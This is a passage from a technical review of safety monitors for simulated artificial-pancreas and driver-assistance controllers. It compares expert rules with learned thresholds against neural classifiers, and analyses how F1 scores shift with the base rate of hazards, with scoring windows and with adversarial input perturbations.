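| Thresholds learned from | False positive rate | Missed hazards | F1 | Detected hazards with an early alarm |
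|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-free data | 1% | 27% | 0.83 | 95.1% |
| Faulty data | 1% | 2% | 0.96 | 99.2% |

Almost the whole difference in F1 arises because the monitor with fault-free thresholds missed more hazards. Together, F1 and the miss rate imply a precision of roughly 95% for both sets of thresholds, so an alarm was about equally likely to be correct with either set. Missed hazards are more dangerous for a patient than false alarms, and they are the kind of error expected in theory when training data contain few hazards.

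Threshold tightening can cause the monitor to miss hazards. One rule gives an alarm when the controller keeps the insulin rate unchanged while glucose is low and falling, but only if insulin on board is above a set limit. Suppose that in fault-free runs, every such episode that ended in harm had at least 3 units of insulin on board. Tightening then puts the limit just below 3 units. If a fault later causes the same danger with 2 units on board, the monitor gives no alarm. Recordings with faults include more episodes of this kind, so tightening on them lowers the limit to cover them.

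Learning thresholds from fault-free data improved the rules very little. Zhou and colleagues also ran the same rules on the OpenAPS simulator without learning any thresholds, and that version had an F1 of 0.81 and missed 30% of hazards. The monitor with fault-free thresholds had an F1 of 0.83 and missed 27%. Nearly all of the benefit of learning came from recordings with faults.

Neither paper explains why the share of missed hazards was 9% in one study and 27% in the other. The extended study used a shorter labelling window than the earlier one and evaluated sequences of commands rather than single commands. Either change could alter both the thresholds and the number of misses, so the two figures are best read as a rough range for this one system.

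The same figures can't be assumed to hold for neural classifiers, which have to learn more from the data. Only the numerical limits in the rules depended on the data, and even so the misses rose from 2% to 27%. A classifier trained on fault-free data would also have to learn the rules themselves, so it would probably miss more. But nobody has measured this on this testbed, and a classifier could instead raise false alarms at every unfamiliar command.

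### From one patient to another

The extended study also measured the shift from patients in the training data to new patients, which any real device would face. The researchers learned one set of thresholds from the faulty data of a random 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%. They compared this population-based monitor with one whose thresholds came from each patient's own faulty data.

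| Thresholds | False positive rate | Missed hazards | F1 | Detected hazards with an early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based | 8% | 8% | 0.89 | 92.2% |
| Patient-specific | 1% | 0% | 0.96 | 100% |

Both kinds of error increased here. This would be expected if patients differ in how much insulin they tolerate, because a shared limit would be too strict for some and too loose for others. With ten patients per simulator, 30% is only three people. The share of injected faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across the Glucosym patients, so the result may depend a good deal on which three were drawn.

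Differences between patients may also have affected the comparison of fault-free and faulty thresholds. Zhou and colleagues describe the fault-free thresholds as population-based, but the scores they give for thresholds from faulty data are identical to those of their standard monitor, which they tuned to each patient. If the two sets of thresholds differed in patient-specific tuning as well as in the presence of faults, the faults account for only part of the gap, though probably the larger part. Population-based thresholds from faulty data missed 8% of hazards, whereas the fault-free thresholds missed 27%. Of these two sets, only the one from faulty data raised the rate of false alarms.

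A patient-specific monitor is the most accurate option in these results but the hardest to build for a real person, because it needs recordings of that person in danger, which nobody can ethically produce on purpose. One alternative is to estimate a patient's profile from ordinary records and inject the faults into a simulation of that patient. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first step, using data from a six-month clinical trial. They fitted the simulator to ten days of a patient's records and compared its output with the remaining 170. In the example they show, the simulated glucose matched the real values well for six hours and then diverged, which they attribute to food and activity that the simulator could not predict. The monitor also needs new data after it is in use. *KnowSafe* states that a change in the patient's physiology, the surroundings or the device's configuration requires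 recalibration or retraining.

### What the simulations leave out

The main strength of fault injection is that researchers can simulate the same patient twice, with the same starting glucose and software, once with a fault and once without, and attribute any difference to the fault. Records of real treatment don't allow this comparison because they show each period only as it happened. Researchers can also simulate thousands of hazards without hurting anyone. The simulations are good evidence that a monitor can lose accuracy when faults disappear.

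These experiments are much weaker evidence of how much accuracy a classifier would lose in a working device. The simulated night contains no meals, exercise or illness, which are the main reasons glucose is hard to control. Glucose is much less well controlled in ordinary treatment than in a fault-free simulation. In the testbed paper, OpenAPS kept simulated patients' glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 93.5% of the time, and Basal-Bolus did so 79.5% of the time. The real patients in the clinical trial were in that range 66.2% of the time and above it 32.1% of the time.

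This could make the loss larger or smaller. Meals would create glucose patterns absent from the quiet nights used to train the classifier, and it would probably make more mistakes on them. But real fault-free operation would also contain more hazards than simulated operation, which by itself would raise F1. The extended study includes a test on the trial's recordings, but its monitors were trained and tested on the same kind of data, so the test does not show which way the loss would change.

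The mix of faults is also artificial. Each of the 14 faults had an equal share of the runs, while in real pumps some defects are common and others may never occur. About a third of the training runs ended in a hazard because the researchers chose faults that would often do harm. A classifier trained on another mix could have a higher or lower F1 on the same fault-free test. Every fault type appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would handle a new one. The researchers could have tested this by leaving one type out of training, such as the frozen glucose value, and evaluating the classifiers on that type alone.

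The main experiment also leaves out sensor faults, which would cause both the rules and the classifiers to make errors. The rule monitor's 3.9% therefore applies only to controller faults.

### Replications and the missing test

The results on this testbed come from one group at the University of Virginia. *Synthesis of a Context-Aware Safety Monitor for an Artificial Pancreas System* (Ahmed, 2019), a master's thesis by one of the 2021 study's co-authors, combined expert rules with a simulation of the patient and tested the resulting monitor on OpenAPS and Glucosym. The monitor improved F1 by up to 23% over a baseline and gave 175 false alarms where the baseline gave 649, but it warned 33 minutes later. The group had therefore obtained good results from expert rules before the 2021 study. Because the thesis came from the same group and used the same controller and simulator, it doesn't count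 as independent support for that study.

The later papers reuse the testbed but do not repeat the comparison that produced the 48.9%. The main text of the extended study omits it, although the study covers more systems and monitors. *KnowSafe* comes closest to a practical answer, because it trained its models on normal and hazardous data together. Its neural network forecasts glucose over the next half hour and raises an alarm if the forecast leaves the safe range. Training penalizes forecasts that change implausibly fast. On held-out runs, the network missed no hazards and had an F1 of 0.997 on Glucosym and 0.993 on UVA-Padova. These scores are far above those of the 2021 classifiers, but Zhou and colleagues defined hazards differently, as any glucose value outside 70 to 180 mg/dL, and gave one verdict per run. The held-out runs also contained the same fault types as the training runs. The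 paper gives no separate score for fault-free runs, so accuracy on those runs could be low despite the high overall scores.

No other laboratory appears to have published a replication, and nobody appears to have published a test on this system of a neural classifier trained only on fault-free data. Both would be fairly easy to do because the group has put its simulators, fault injection program and data online. A useful experiment would train each classifier once on faulty simulations and once on fault-free ones, test both versions under both conditions, and report precision, recall and the share of hazardous cases for each test.

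The main obstacle is the shortage of hazards in fault-free runs. With 70 distinct runs per simulator, a classifier would have almost no hazardous examples to learn from, and a poor result would reflect the size of the training set more than the absence of faults. Adding meals, exercise and more patient profiles would produce hazards while every component still worked. The researchers could then train both versions of a classifier on the same number of hazardous examples, so that any remaining difference would come from the kind of hazard in each training set.

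## How much of the fall in F1 comes from the rarity of hazards

F1 was at least 48.9% lower on fault-free data than on faulty data. Because F1 depends on how common hazards are, part of this drop may come from hazards being rarer without faults rather than from higher error rates. The error rates in the 2021 study allow a rough estimate of how large that part could be.

### F1 as a function of the base rate

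Let p be the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Of all cases, a share pT are hazards that the monitor catches, p(1 − T) are hazards that it misses, and (1 − p)F are false alarms. F1 equals twice the catches divided by twice the catches plus both kinds of error:

F1 = 2pT / (2pT + p(1 − T) + (1 − p)F) = 2pT / (p(1 + T) + (1 − p)F)

If the monitor never gave a false alarm, the base rate p would cancel out of F1. Otherwise, as hazards become rarer, the monitor catches fewer of them but still raises about as many false alarms. Once p is small compared with the false-alarm rate F, most alarms are false. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an extreme case. With the detection rate T fixed at 0.80 and F at 0.10, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016 as the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%.

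The effect also appears in real data. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used one detector of sudden price moves to look for scheduled economic announcements in three sets of dates. Its precision was 1.00 when real announcements made up 100% of the set, 0.91 at 82% and 0.18 at 10%. Bayes' rule predicted the last figure to within 3.3%. The prediction used the recall measured on each set, which ranged from 90% down to about two-thirds, so prevalence was not the only thing that changed.

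A change in the base rate can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers, as Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. It would do so for two classifiers that the 2021 study tested on the UVA-Padova simulator. The MLP missed 45% of hazards but had a false positive rate of 1%, while the decision tree missed almost none but had a false positive rate of 20%. The MLP had the higher F1, 0.67 against 0.62. At a base rate of 50%, the same error rates would give the tree an F1 of 0.91 and the MLP 0.71.

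### The calculation for the artificial pancreas

The 2021 study gives the share of runs that contained a hazard but not the share of five-minute steps that count as hazardous in the scoring. The formula can be solved for it:

p = F1 × F / (2T − F1 × (1 + T − F))

For the MLP on OpenAPS, T was 0.97, F was 0.05 and F1 was 0.86, which gives a base rate of about 15%. The figures for the tree, the LSTM and the rule monitor give 13% to 15%. Baygin and colleagues describe a similar calculation that uses accuracy instead of F1, and warn that rounding can make the result unreliable. Here it would give 50%, because it divides one difference of a few hundredths by another.

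The base rate of hazards in the fault-free runs is unknown, but 2% is a reasonable guess because about 2.4% of the OpenAPS runs became hazardous before any fault began.

The table applies two pairs of error rates to several base rates. The first pair is the MLP's and the second is close to the rule monitor's.

| Base rate | F1 (T = 0.97, F = 0.05) | Precision | F1 (T = 0.99, F = 0.01) | Precision |
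|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.86 | 77% | 0.97 | 95% |
| 7% | 0.74 | 59% | 0.93 | 88% |
| 2% | 0.44 | 28% | 0.80 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.28 | 16% | 0.66 | 50% |

When the hazard rate drops from 15% to 2%, F1 falls by 49% for the first monitor and by 17% for the second. Rarer hazards alone could therefore produce a fall as large as the reported one, even if the classifier treats each case the same way. The calculation doesn't show that this happened, because the 15% is inferred from rounded figures and the 2% is assumed.

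Some evidence suggests that the rarity of hazards doesn't explain the whole fall. If it did, the rule monitor would have lost 17% of its F1, but it lost only 3.9%. If the rule monitor's error rates stayed the same, the base rate of hazards in the fault-free runs was about 7%. At that base rate, the MLP would have lost only about 15% of its F1 if its error rates had also stayed the same. It lost 49%, so its false positive rate would also have had to rise from 5% to about 18%, or its recall to fall from 97% to about 47%.

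Rarity could still explain the whole fall in F1 if the rules became more accurate on fault-free data. This is plausible because the rules react to unsafe commands, and a working controller issues few of them. But the explanation requires fairly specific rates. The LSTM gave fewer false alarms than the MLP, so for rarity alone to lower its F1 by 48.9% as well, the base rate would have to be about 1.6%. The rule monitor's false positive rate would then have to drop from about 1% to 0.2%. Rarity probably explains a good part of the fall, but the published figures don't show how much.

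In the opposite direction, from fault-free training to faulty operation, the base rate rises and can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose a classifier has the MLP's error rates and an F1 of 0.44 on fault-free data, where the base rate is 2%. If faults raise the base rate to 15%, its recall could fall from 97% to 36% and F1 would still be 0.44. The comparison of learned thresholds in the extended study avoids this problem because both sets of thresholds were scored on faulty data.

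### How to separate the two causes

The simplest remedy is to report recall (T) and the false-alarm rate among safe cases (F) separately for fault-free and faulty data. If neither differs between the two conditions, the whole fall in F1 comes from the change in the base rate of hazards. If T drops or F rises, the classifier's behaviour has changed.

Another option is the area under the ROC curve, which plots T against F as the alarm threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so the base rate does not affect it. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, the area was 0.866 at base rates of both 50% and 1%, while average precision, which summarizes precision across thresholds, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Calculating the area requires a graded risk score, which a yes-or-no rule does not supply.

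F1 itself can be recomputed at a fixed base rate. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by multiplying the number of false positives by

p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))

where p is the base rate in the test data and p₀ is the reference rate. Suppose that 10,000 fault-free steps include 200 hazardous ones, and that a monitor catches 194 of them and gives 490 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.44. With a reference rate of 15%, the multiplier is 0.116, the 490 false alarms count as 57, and F1 becomes 0.86. If the monitor also scored 0.86 on faulty data with a base rate of 15%, rarity would explain the entire fall. A corrected score of 0.60 would mean that much of the loss had another cause.

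The alarm threshold can distort such comparisons too. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, a 2026 paper, compared classifiers on a dataset in which diabetes was more common in the test population than in the training population. With every threshold fixed at 0.5, one method appeared to improve F1 by 0.089. The advantage disappeared when the baseline's threshold was also tuned on the training population. A fair comparison of rules and classifiers would likewise require tuning every monitor's threshold on the same data.

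None of these corrections makes up for a shortage of hazards. If the fault-free runs contained five independent hazards and a classifier caught four, its recall would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 28% to 99%. The ROC area is also unstable when hazards are few. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested detectors that produced random scores on 250 recordings, each with one anomaly. On a quarter of the recordings, the best of about ten random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector's ROC area. Brabec and colleagues recommend using all the test data to estimate T and F, then calculating precision for any base rate of interest, rather than discarding data to match the real base rate.

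### What rare hazards mean for the user

A patient whose alarms are mostly false has a problem, whatever the cause. Siblini and colleagues similarly argue that a score that depends on the base rate isn't defective, because it reflects part of the difficulty of the task. They add that the ROC area gives false alarms too little weight when the cases of interest are rare. With the MLP's error rates, 77% of alarms are correct at a base rate of 15% but only 28% at 2%. False alarms rise only from about 43 to 49 per 1,000 steps, but there are far fewer real warnings, so a patient could reasonably start to ignore the device.

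The consequences may be worse if the monitor can change the dose. Zhou and colleagues reran faulty simulations with monitors that corrected the insulin rate after each alarm. The MLP prevented 39% of hazards but caused 177 new ones through false alarms, while the rule monitor prevented 54% and caused 8. If these were the 8,820 OpenAPS runs, the MLP prevented nearly 1,200 hazards. If only 2.4% of the runs had been heading for a hazard, and the monitors had performed as before on both hazardous and safe runs, the MLP would have prevented about 80 hazards and caused about 260, while the rules would have prevented about 115 and caused about 12. On these assumptions, the rarity of hazards alone would make the MLP do more harm than good in fault-free operation.

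The right repair still depends on why F1 fell. If hazards have only become rarer, the developer can raise the alarm threshold, although the classifier will then miss more of them. If the classifier no longer recognises hazards, a higher threshold will make it miss even more, and the classifier needs new training data or a different design.

### Scoring alarms over time

F1 also depends on what counts as one case. When Zhou and colleagues score with a tolerance window, each five-minute step is a case, and it is positive if a hazard follows within the window. Once an alarm has sounded in the window before a hazard, the later steps in that window also count as correct, even if the alarm has stopped. With a 12-step window, a single alarm at the first step could therefore count as 12 true positives, whereas a single false alarm adds only one false positive.

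The length of the window also affects the base rate. In a run of 150 steps with one brief hazard, a 12-step window makes 8% of the steps positive and a 24-step window makes 16%. With the MLP's error rates, F1 would be 0.76 with the shorter window and 0.87 with the longer one. The 2021 study does not give its window length.

Zhou and colleagues adapted this method from *Statistical Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Sequences* (Scharwächter, 2020). Scharwächter warns that tolerance can make a detector look better than it is, using the example of detecting earthquakes from bursts of tweets. Shuffling the earthquake dates at random showed how well the detector would score by chance. As the tolerance grew, scores on the shuffled dates rose faster than scores on the real dates, so the detector's advantage over chance shrank. With a tolerance of two days, the detector's precision was only 0.56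 and its recall 0.49, but none of 10,000 shuffles did as well. Scharwächter recommends always reporting this comparison with chance.

Point adjustment, a more generous rule, was for years the standard in research on time-series anomalies. If a detector flags any point in an anomaly, it gets credit for the entire anomaly, including the part before the alarm. When Lyu tested this rule, random scores reached an F1 of 0.89. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also warns that widely used metrics in this field inflate results. The tolerance window is stricter because it gives no credit for steps before the first alarm and still counts each false alarm, but it also lets one hit earn credit for many steps.

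The study's other method gives one verdict for each part of a run, so a single false alarm makes the whole part count as wrong. The OpenAPS results show how much this changes the scores.

| Monitor | False positive rate, by step | False positive rate, by part of run | F1, by step | F1, by part of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8% | 56% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| MLP | 5% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
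| LSTM | 4% | 24% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Expert rules with learned thresholds | 1% | 12% | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The same MLP, with the same alarms, has an F1 of 0.86 when scored by step and 0.70 when scored by part of run. The score falls because the false positive rate rises from 5% to 25%. The base rate of hazards is also higher by part of run, at about 23%, but that change by itself would have raised F1 to 0.91. If false alarms were spread evenly at random, a rate of 5% per step would put at least one in nearly every stretch of 75 steps, so the MLP's false alarms must be concentrated in a minority of runs. On UVA-Padova, the decision tree had an F1 of 0.62 by step but only 0.41 by part of run, the same as an alarm that never stopped would have scored.

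The 2021 study does not specify which method produced the 48.9%. Scoring by step seems more likely, because the rule monitor's F1 fell by only 3.9%. With the other method, a drop in the base rate from 23% to 2.4% would cut the rule monitor's F1 by 65% and the MLP's by 77% if their error rates stayed the same.

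## Safety rules with learned thresholds and classifiers trained on rules

The rule monitor lost 3.9% of its F1 on fault-free data, while the classifiers lost at least 48.9%. Rarer hazards may not fully explain this difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute the monitor's smaller loss to its weak supervision. Whether they are right depends on how much of the monitor comes from the experts and how much from the data.

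### From hazard analysis to a rule

The experts begin with the accidents they want to prevent, here the complications of low and high glucose, and work back to the hazards that can cause them, too much or too little insulin. They then choose the quantities the monitor will use: glucose, insulin on board, and the rate at which each is changing. Next they list every combination of these quantities with the controller's four commands (increase, reduce, keep or stop insulin). If glucose can be above or below target, and glucose and insulin on board can each be rising, falling or steady, there are 72 combinations. Finally the experts mark the combinations that could lead to a hazard. A program can generate the list, and simulations can help the experts mark it. They don't need to know the exact limits at this stage.

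For the artificial pancreas, the analysis produced 12 rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. An STL formula joins inequalities, such as "glucose is above 120", with *and*, *or* and *not*, and adds operators for time. The operator G ("globally") requires a statement to hold at every moment in an interval, and F ("eventually") requires it to hold at one moment or more. The first rule in the extended study is:

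G[start, end] (glucose > target *and* glucose rising *and* insulin on board falling *and* insulin on board < β₁ *and* command = reduce insulin ⇒ F[0, T] high-glucose hazard)

The rule predicts a high-glucose hazard within time T if the controller reduces insulin while glucose is above target and rising, and while insulin on board is falling and already below β₁, the rule's only unknown.

For example, a patient's glucose is 210 mg/dL and rising, insulin on board is 0.8 units and falling, β₁ is 1.9, and the controller reduces the insulin rate. Every condition holds, so the monitor raises an alarm immediately instead of waiting for the hazard to occur. With 3 units on board, it would not raise an alarm, because the insulin already delivered may still bring glucose down. The 2021 study words the rule as a prohibition (in this situation, the controller must not reduce insulin), but the monitor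 checks the same conditions.

Each rule also identifies the type of hazard, which determines whether the patient needs more insulin or less. The classifiers at first gave only a yes or no. When Zhou and colleagues retrained them to also predict the type, each classifier's miss rate rose by at least 14.3% and its accuracy fell by 0.8% to 2.3%. The rule monitor's results stayed the same.

### Setting the limit

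STL also gives each inequality a numerical margin, r, which makes it possible to learn a limit such as β₁. For "x is at least β" the margin is x − β, and for "insulin on board is below β₁" it is β₁ minus the insulin on board. The inequality holds if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative. Two conditions joined by *and* have the smaller of their two margins, and two joined by *or* have the larger. Likewise, G takes the smallest margin over its interval and F the largest, so one number measures how close a whole recording comes to breaking a formula.

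Threshold tightening looks for a value of β₁ that covers the hazardous recordings in which the rest of the rule applied. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues show in *TeLEx*, a method for learning STL formulas from examples that satisfy them, that choosing the limit with the largest margin would be a mistake. In their example, a car slows down within six seconds of starting a turn, and the goal is to find the speed α that it drops to. The car in the recording slows to 8. A limit of α = 8 therefore has a margin of 0, α = 10 has a margin of 2, and α = 1,000 has a margin of 992, although it is useless as a description of the car. Minimising the absolute size of the margin works better, but a limit of 7.99 then scores almost as well as 8, even though the recording violates it.

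Jha and colleagues instead look for the limit that maximises a "tightness" score:

tightness(r) = 1 / (r + e^(−kr)) − e^(−r)

The score is negative when the recording violates the limit and zero at the boundary. It peaks just inside the boundary and then declines as the limit becomes looser. The constant k, which is at least 1, sets how sharp the peak is. A larger k also moves the peak closer to the boundary, from a margin of about 0.64 at k = 2 to about 0.24 at k = 10. From 221 seconds of recorded driving, the method produced the rule that the car's speed stays at or below 22.01 during sharp turns, with a margin of only 0.004.

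Zhou and colleagues built on this idea. The loss function in their 2021 study, which the algorithm minimises, is

loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

The first term grows exponentially when a hazardous example falls outside the limit. The second grows in proportion to the slack when the limit is too loose. The third is a smooth step that rewards being on the correct side. The extended study gives a different last term, 1 / (r + e^(−2r)). Neither paper mentions the change, so one version may be a misprint. The table gives both.

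| Margin r | Loss (2021 study) | Loss (extended study) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.37 | 5.37 |
| −1 | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.64 |

In the 2021 version, the loss is 5.37 when the limit misses a hazardous example by 2, but only 1.15 when it leaves 2 to spare. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.5, or about 0.27 in the later version, so the best limit for a single example leaves a little room.

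The later version equals r minus the TeLEx tightness score with k = 2. The added r probably speeds up the search, because the tightness score has little slope for an algorithm to follow far from the boundary. In a preliminary test on 50 simulations of one patient, Zhou and colleagues found that their method took 0.02 seconds to settle on limits and produced a monitor with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 21.79 seconds and 0.60 for TeLEx.

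Suppose three hazardous episodes had 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 units of insulin on board. Minimising the total 2021 loss puts β₁ at about 1.92, which covers all three. But if nine episodes had 1.0 unit and a tenth had 2.5, the same calculation would give 1.68, which would not cover the tenth. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement that no hazardous example has a negative margin. The tenth episode alone then raises the limit to 2.5, so a single odd or mislabelled recording can loosen a rule and cause false alarms. Unlike conformal prediction, tightening does not bound the false-alarm rate, because it never uses the safe recordings.

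### Why a rule might survive a shift

The rule monitor learns 12 numbers, eleven limits on insulin on board and one on glucose, while the MLP has 32,768 weights between its two main layers alone. With so few numbers to adjust, the rule monitor has little capacity to fit the patterns that injected faults leave in the data, such as a dose stuck at its maximum.

The experts also fix the direction of each inequality. Training can change β₁ from 1 unit to 3, but it cannot reverse the inequality and make the rule warn of high glucose when there is a lot of insulin on board. The rule therefore still gives sensible results outside its training data. For example, if glucose is 400 and rising with almost no insulin on board, a command to reduce insulin triggers an alarm even if glucose never went above 300 in the training runs.

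Every rule includes the controller's command. In the earlier example of two classifiers that agreed on all fault-free data, one did not use the command and would have warned too late. A rule monitor cannot omit the command, because learning changes only the limits in its rules.

The share of hazards in the training data has no direct effect on the limits either. Doubling the number of safe runs would not change β₁, whereas a classifier would learn that hazards are rarer. The 2021 labels marked ordinary readings before a fault as unsafe if harm came later. Bad labels like these could loosen a limit, but the rules can still respond to such a reading only when it comes with one of the listed combinations.

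These arguments apply best when a rule is learned from faulty data and applied to fault-free data. In the opposite direction, the rule still has the right form, but its threshold may be learned from too few hazards, which is why the thresholds learned from fault-free data missed so many.

A threshold can also be wrong for a new patient. The 2021 study gives results for three patients on faulty data, using thresholds learned either from the patient's own runs or from a wider group of patients. F1 was 0.94, 0.97 and 0.97 with the patients' own thresholds, but 0.80, 0.84 and 0.78 with the group's. The miss rate rose from 0–2% to 21–28%, while the false alarm rate stayed below 1%. The relative loss in F1, 13% to 20%, is several times the 3.9% loss, so rules that resist one kind of shift can still lose accuracy under another.

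### Knowledge, size and labels

Unlike the classifiers, the rule monitor has a structure chosen by experts, has far fewer adjustable parameters, and learns only from hazardous examples. Any of these differences could explain its small loss on fault-free data, and the 2021 comparison changed them all together. Zhou and colleagues credit weak supervision, but their experiment did not test that hypothesis separately.

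Each path through a decision tree is a list of inequalities that ends in a verdict, much like a rule, but the training data determine which quantities appear and the direction of each inequality. The paper's decision tree still lost at least 48.9% of its F1, so using simple thresholds does not by itself protect a monitor from the shift. This narrows the possible explanations somewhat but leaves the others open, because the paper does not give the tree's size and the tree learned from full labels.

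Tests of the rules without learned limits show how much the experts' contribution achieves by itself. In *Robustness Testing*, Zhou and colleagues used a version of the pancreas rules with no limits on insulin on board. The extended study tested the rules with untuned limits and with learned ones. Its last test system was OpenPilot, the driver-assistance software. All the F1 scores below come from faulty data, and the learned models were also trained on faulty data.

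| Monitor | OpenAPS | UVA-Padova | OpenPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules without insulin limits | 0.73 | 0.56 | – |
| Rules with untuned limits | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Rules with learned limits | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Best ordinary neural network in the extended study | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On every system, the untuned rules did worse than the best neural network, and learning the limits removed most or all of the difference. Expert knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain the monitor's accuracy during faults. It could still explain why that accuracy carried over to fault-free data, which these scores don't measure.

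The untuned rules would be a useful control for that question, though neither study reports such a test. They are not trained on either kind of data, so a drop in their F1 on fault-free runs would have to come from rarer hazards or from situations the rules handle badly.

Three other experiments could separate the remaining causes. The first would fit the same 12 limits using both safe and unsafe examples, changing only the labels. If the monitor still lost little accuracy on fault-free data, weak supervision would not be the reason. The second would limit a decision tree to 12 thresholds to test the effect of size. The third would fix the direction of each input's effect in a large network before training, to test whether the experts' knowledge helps without a small model.

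### The driving simulator

OpenPilot is a test case outside medicine. Its rules use headway time, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. One rule raises an alarm if headway time is below a limit, the car is moving faster than the vehicle ahead, the difference in speed is growing, and the controller is not braking. Each of the six rules has one limit to learn. Some warn of a collision with the vehicle ahead, and others of an unnecessary stop that could cause a collision from behind.

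Zhou and colleagues simulated four situations that are high-risk according to US road-safety statistics. In one, the vehicle ahead drives at a steady 40 mph; in the others, it speeds up and then slows down, slows down and then speeds up, or brakes to a halt. Each run lasted 30 simulated seconds. They injected 1,200 faults per situation, for a total of 4,800 runs, and 39.9% of the runs led to a hazard.

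Here the LSTM did slightly better than the rules, with an F1 of 0.99 against 0.97. It missed under 1% of hazards, while the rules missed 5%. When the researchers gave one verdict for each part of a run, both scored 0.93. The rules reached 0.95 when applied to a single command instead of a sequence. A classifier can therefore match expert rules when it is trained on plenty of examples of a fairly simple system.

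The driving results also show that experts' initial limits can be poor. The untuned rules gave false alarms in 29% of safe cases, and learning the limits cut this to less than 1%. But Zhou and colleagues trained and tested every driving monitor on runs with injected faults and report no fault-free test, so the LSTM's small lead doesn't show which monitor would be more accurate without faults.

### Gaps in the rules

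Better limits cannot make up for missing rules, and the 12 pancreas rules have some gaps. None of them warns of an overdose while glucose is still above target. Suppose glucose is 170 and falling fast, with 5 units of insulin on board, and a fault makes the controller increase the dose. The monitor gives no alarm until glucose drops below the target, and by then the patient has even more insulin on board. The rules also don't cover a controller that reduces insulin while glucose is perfectly steady at 250, though real readings seldom stay that steady for long.

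To test how much harm such gaps could allow, Zhou and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows all the rules and limits and corrupts the controller only when no rule's conditions hold. These attacks caused no hazards in 8,820 runs on each pancreas simulator and 4,800 on the driving simulator, so the rules were complete enough to prevent harm from such attacks in these simulations. When the researchers lowered the limits on headway time in the driving rules, however, some attacks caused hazards without an alarm. This did not happen with limits above one second, and the learned limits were between two and three seconds.

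Real patients can come to harm in ways that the rules and simulations leave out. Exercise, for example, can lower glucose with no change in the insulin dose. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor depends heavily on a complete set of rules and that experts may struggle to write one for a more complex system. They recommend rules with learned limits when balanced data are unavailable or when people need to inspect the monitor's logic. When balanced data are plentiful, they recommend a neural network that learns from both the rules and the examples.

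### Penalising a network for contradicting the rules

Such a network has the same structure as an ordinary classifier, and only its training differs. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = ordinary loss + w × |y − R|

Here y is the network's output, from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, and R is 1 if any rule applies and 0 if none does. The weight w sets how much the rules count, and the researchers chose it so that the penalty was about as large as the ordinary loss. If a rule applies and the network's output is 0.2, the penalty is 0.8w. The monitor doesn't use the rules after training, so it runs as fast as one trained without them.

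The penalty also applies when the network gives an alarm that no rule supports. Suppose half of the training examples of a situation led to harm, but no rule covers it. A network trained without the penalty would learn a risk of 50%. With the penalty, the standard cross-entropy loss and w = 1, the best output falls to 29%, which would probably be too low to trigger an alarm. A missing rule thus reduces accuracy here too, although enough examples can outweigh the penalty if w is small.

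The table shows the F1 scores from the extended study, again with faulty data for both training and testing.

| System | MLP | MLP with penalty | LSTM | LSTM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAPS | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| UVA-Padova | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| OpenPilot | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The penalty raised F1 in three cases and lowered it in three. It helped most on the UVA-Padova simulator, where the ordinary network was weakest, cutting the MLP's misses from 56% to 27%. It hurt both networks in the driving simulator. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's untuned limits, which made poor rules for driving. Using the learned limits in the penalty would be an obvious next step, but they do not report trying it.

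On OpenAPS, the penalty raised the LSTM's F1 by cutting its false positive rate from 4% to almost zero, but its misses rose from 6% to 23%, which is probably a bad trade-off for a patient. The gain itself is also in doubt, because in *Robustness Testing* the penalised LSTM again had an F1 of 0.86, while the ordinary one had the 0.93 mentioned earlier.

When each part of a run counts as one case, the penalised LSTM scored slightly higher than the rules on the two pancreas systems (0.87 against 0.86 and 0.92 against 0.91) but much lower in driving (0.80 against 0.93). The extended study also trained penalised networks on clinical trial recordings, which contain no injected faults, and they had an F1 of 0.85 on other recordings from the same trial. Neither paper trains penalised networks on faulty data and then tests them on fault-free data, so it is unknown whether the penalty would have prevented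 any of the accuracy loss seen in classifiers trained and tested that way.

### Sensor noise and deliberate disturbance

Zhou and colleagues also tested the penalised networks on the shift described earlier, from clean sensor readings to noisy ones. They measured how often noise changed a monitor's classification, which they call robustness error. Training with the penalty reduced this error "on average up to" 22.2%, which could mean either the average or the best case. The penalised networks also kept more of their F1 score than the ordinary ones.

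The researchers then deliberately disturbed the inputs. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which small change to each input would increase its error the most. In one example, a barely visible change turned a verdict of "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence into "safe" with 99.98% confidence. The penalty reduced the robustness error from such attacks by up to 54.2%. Against attackers without access to the network, who had to train a substitute and hope that the same disturbances would work on both, it reduced the error to less than a tenth of its original value.

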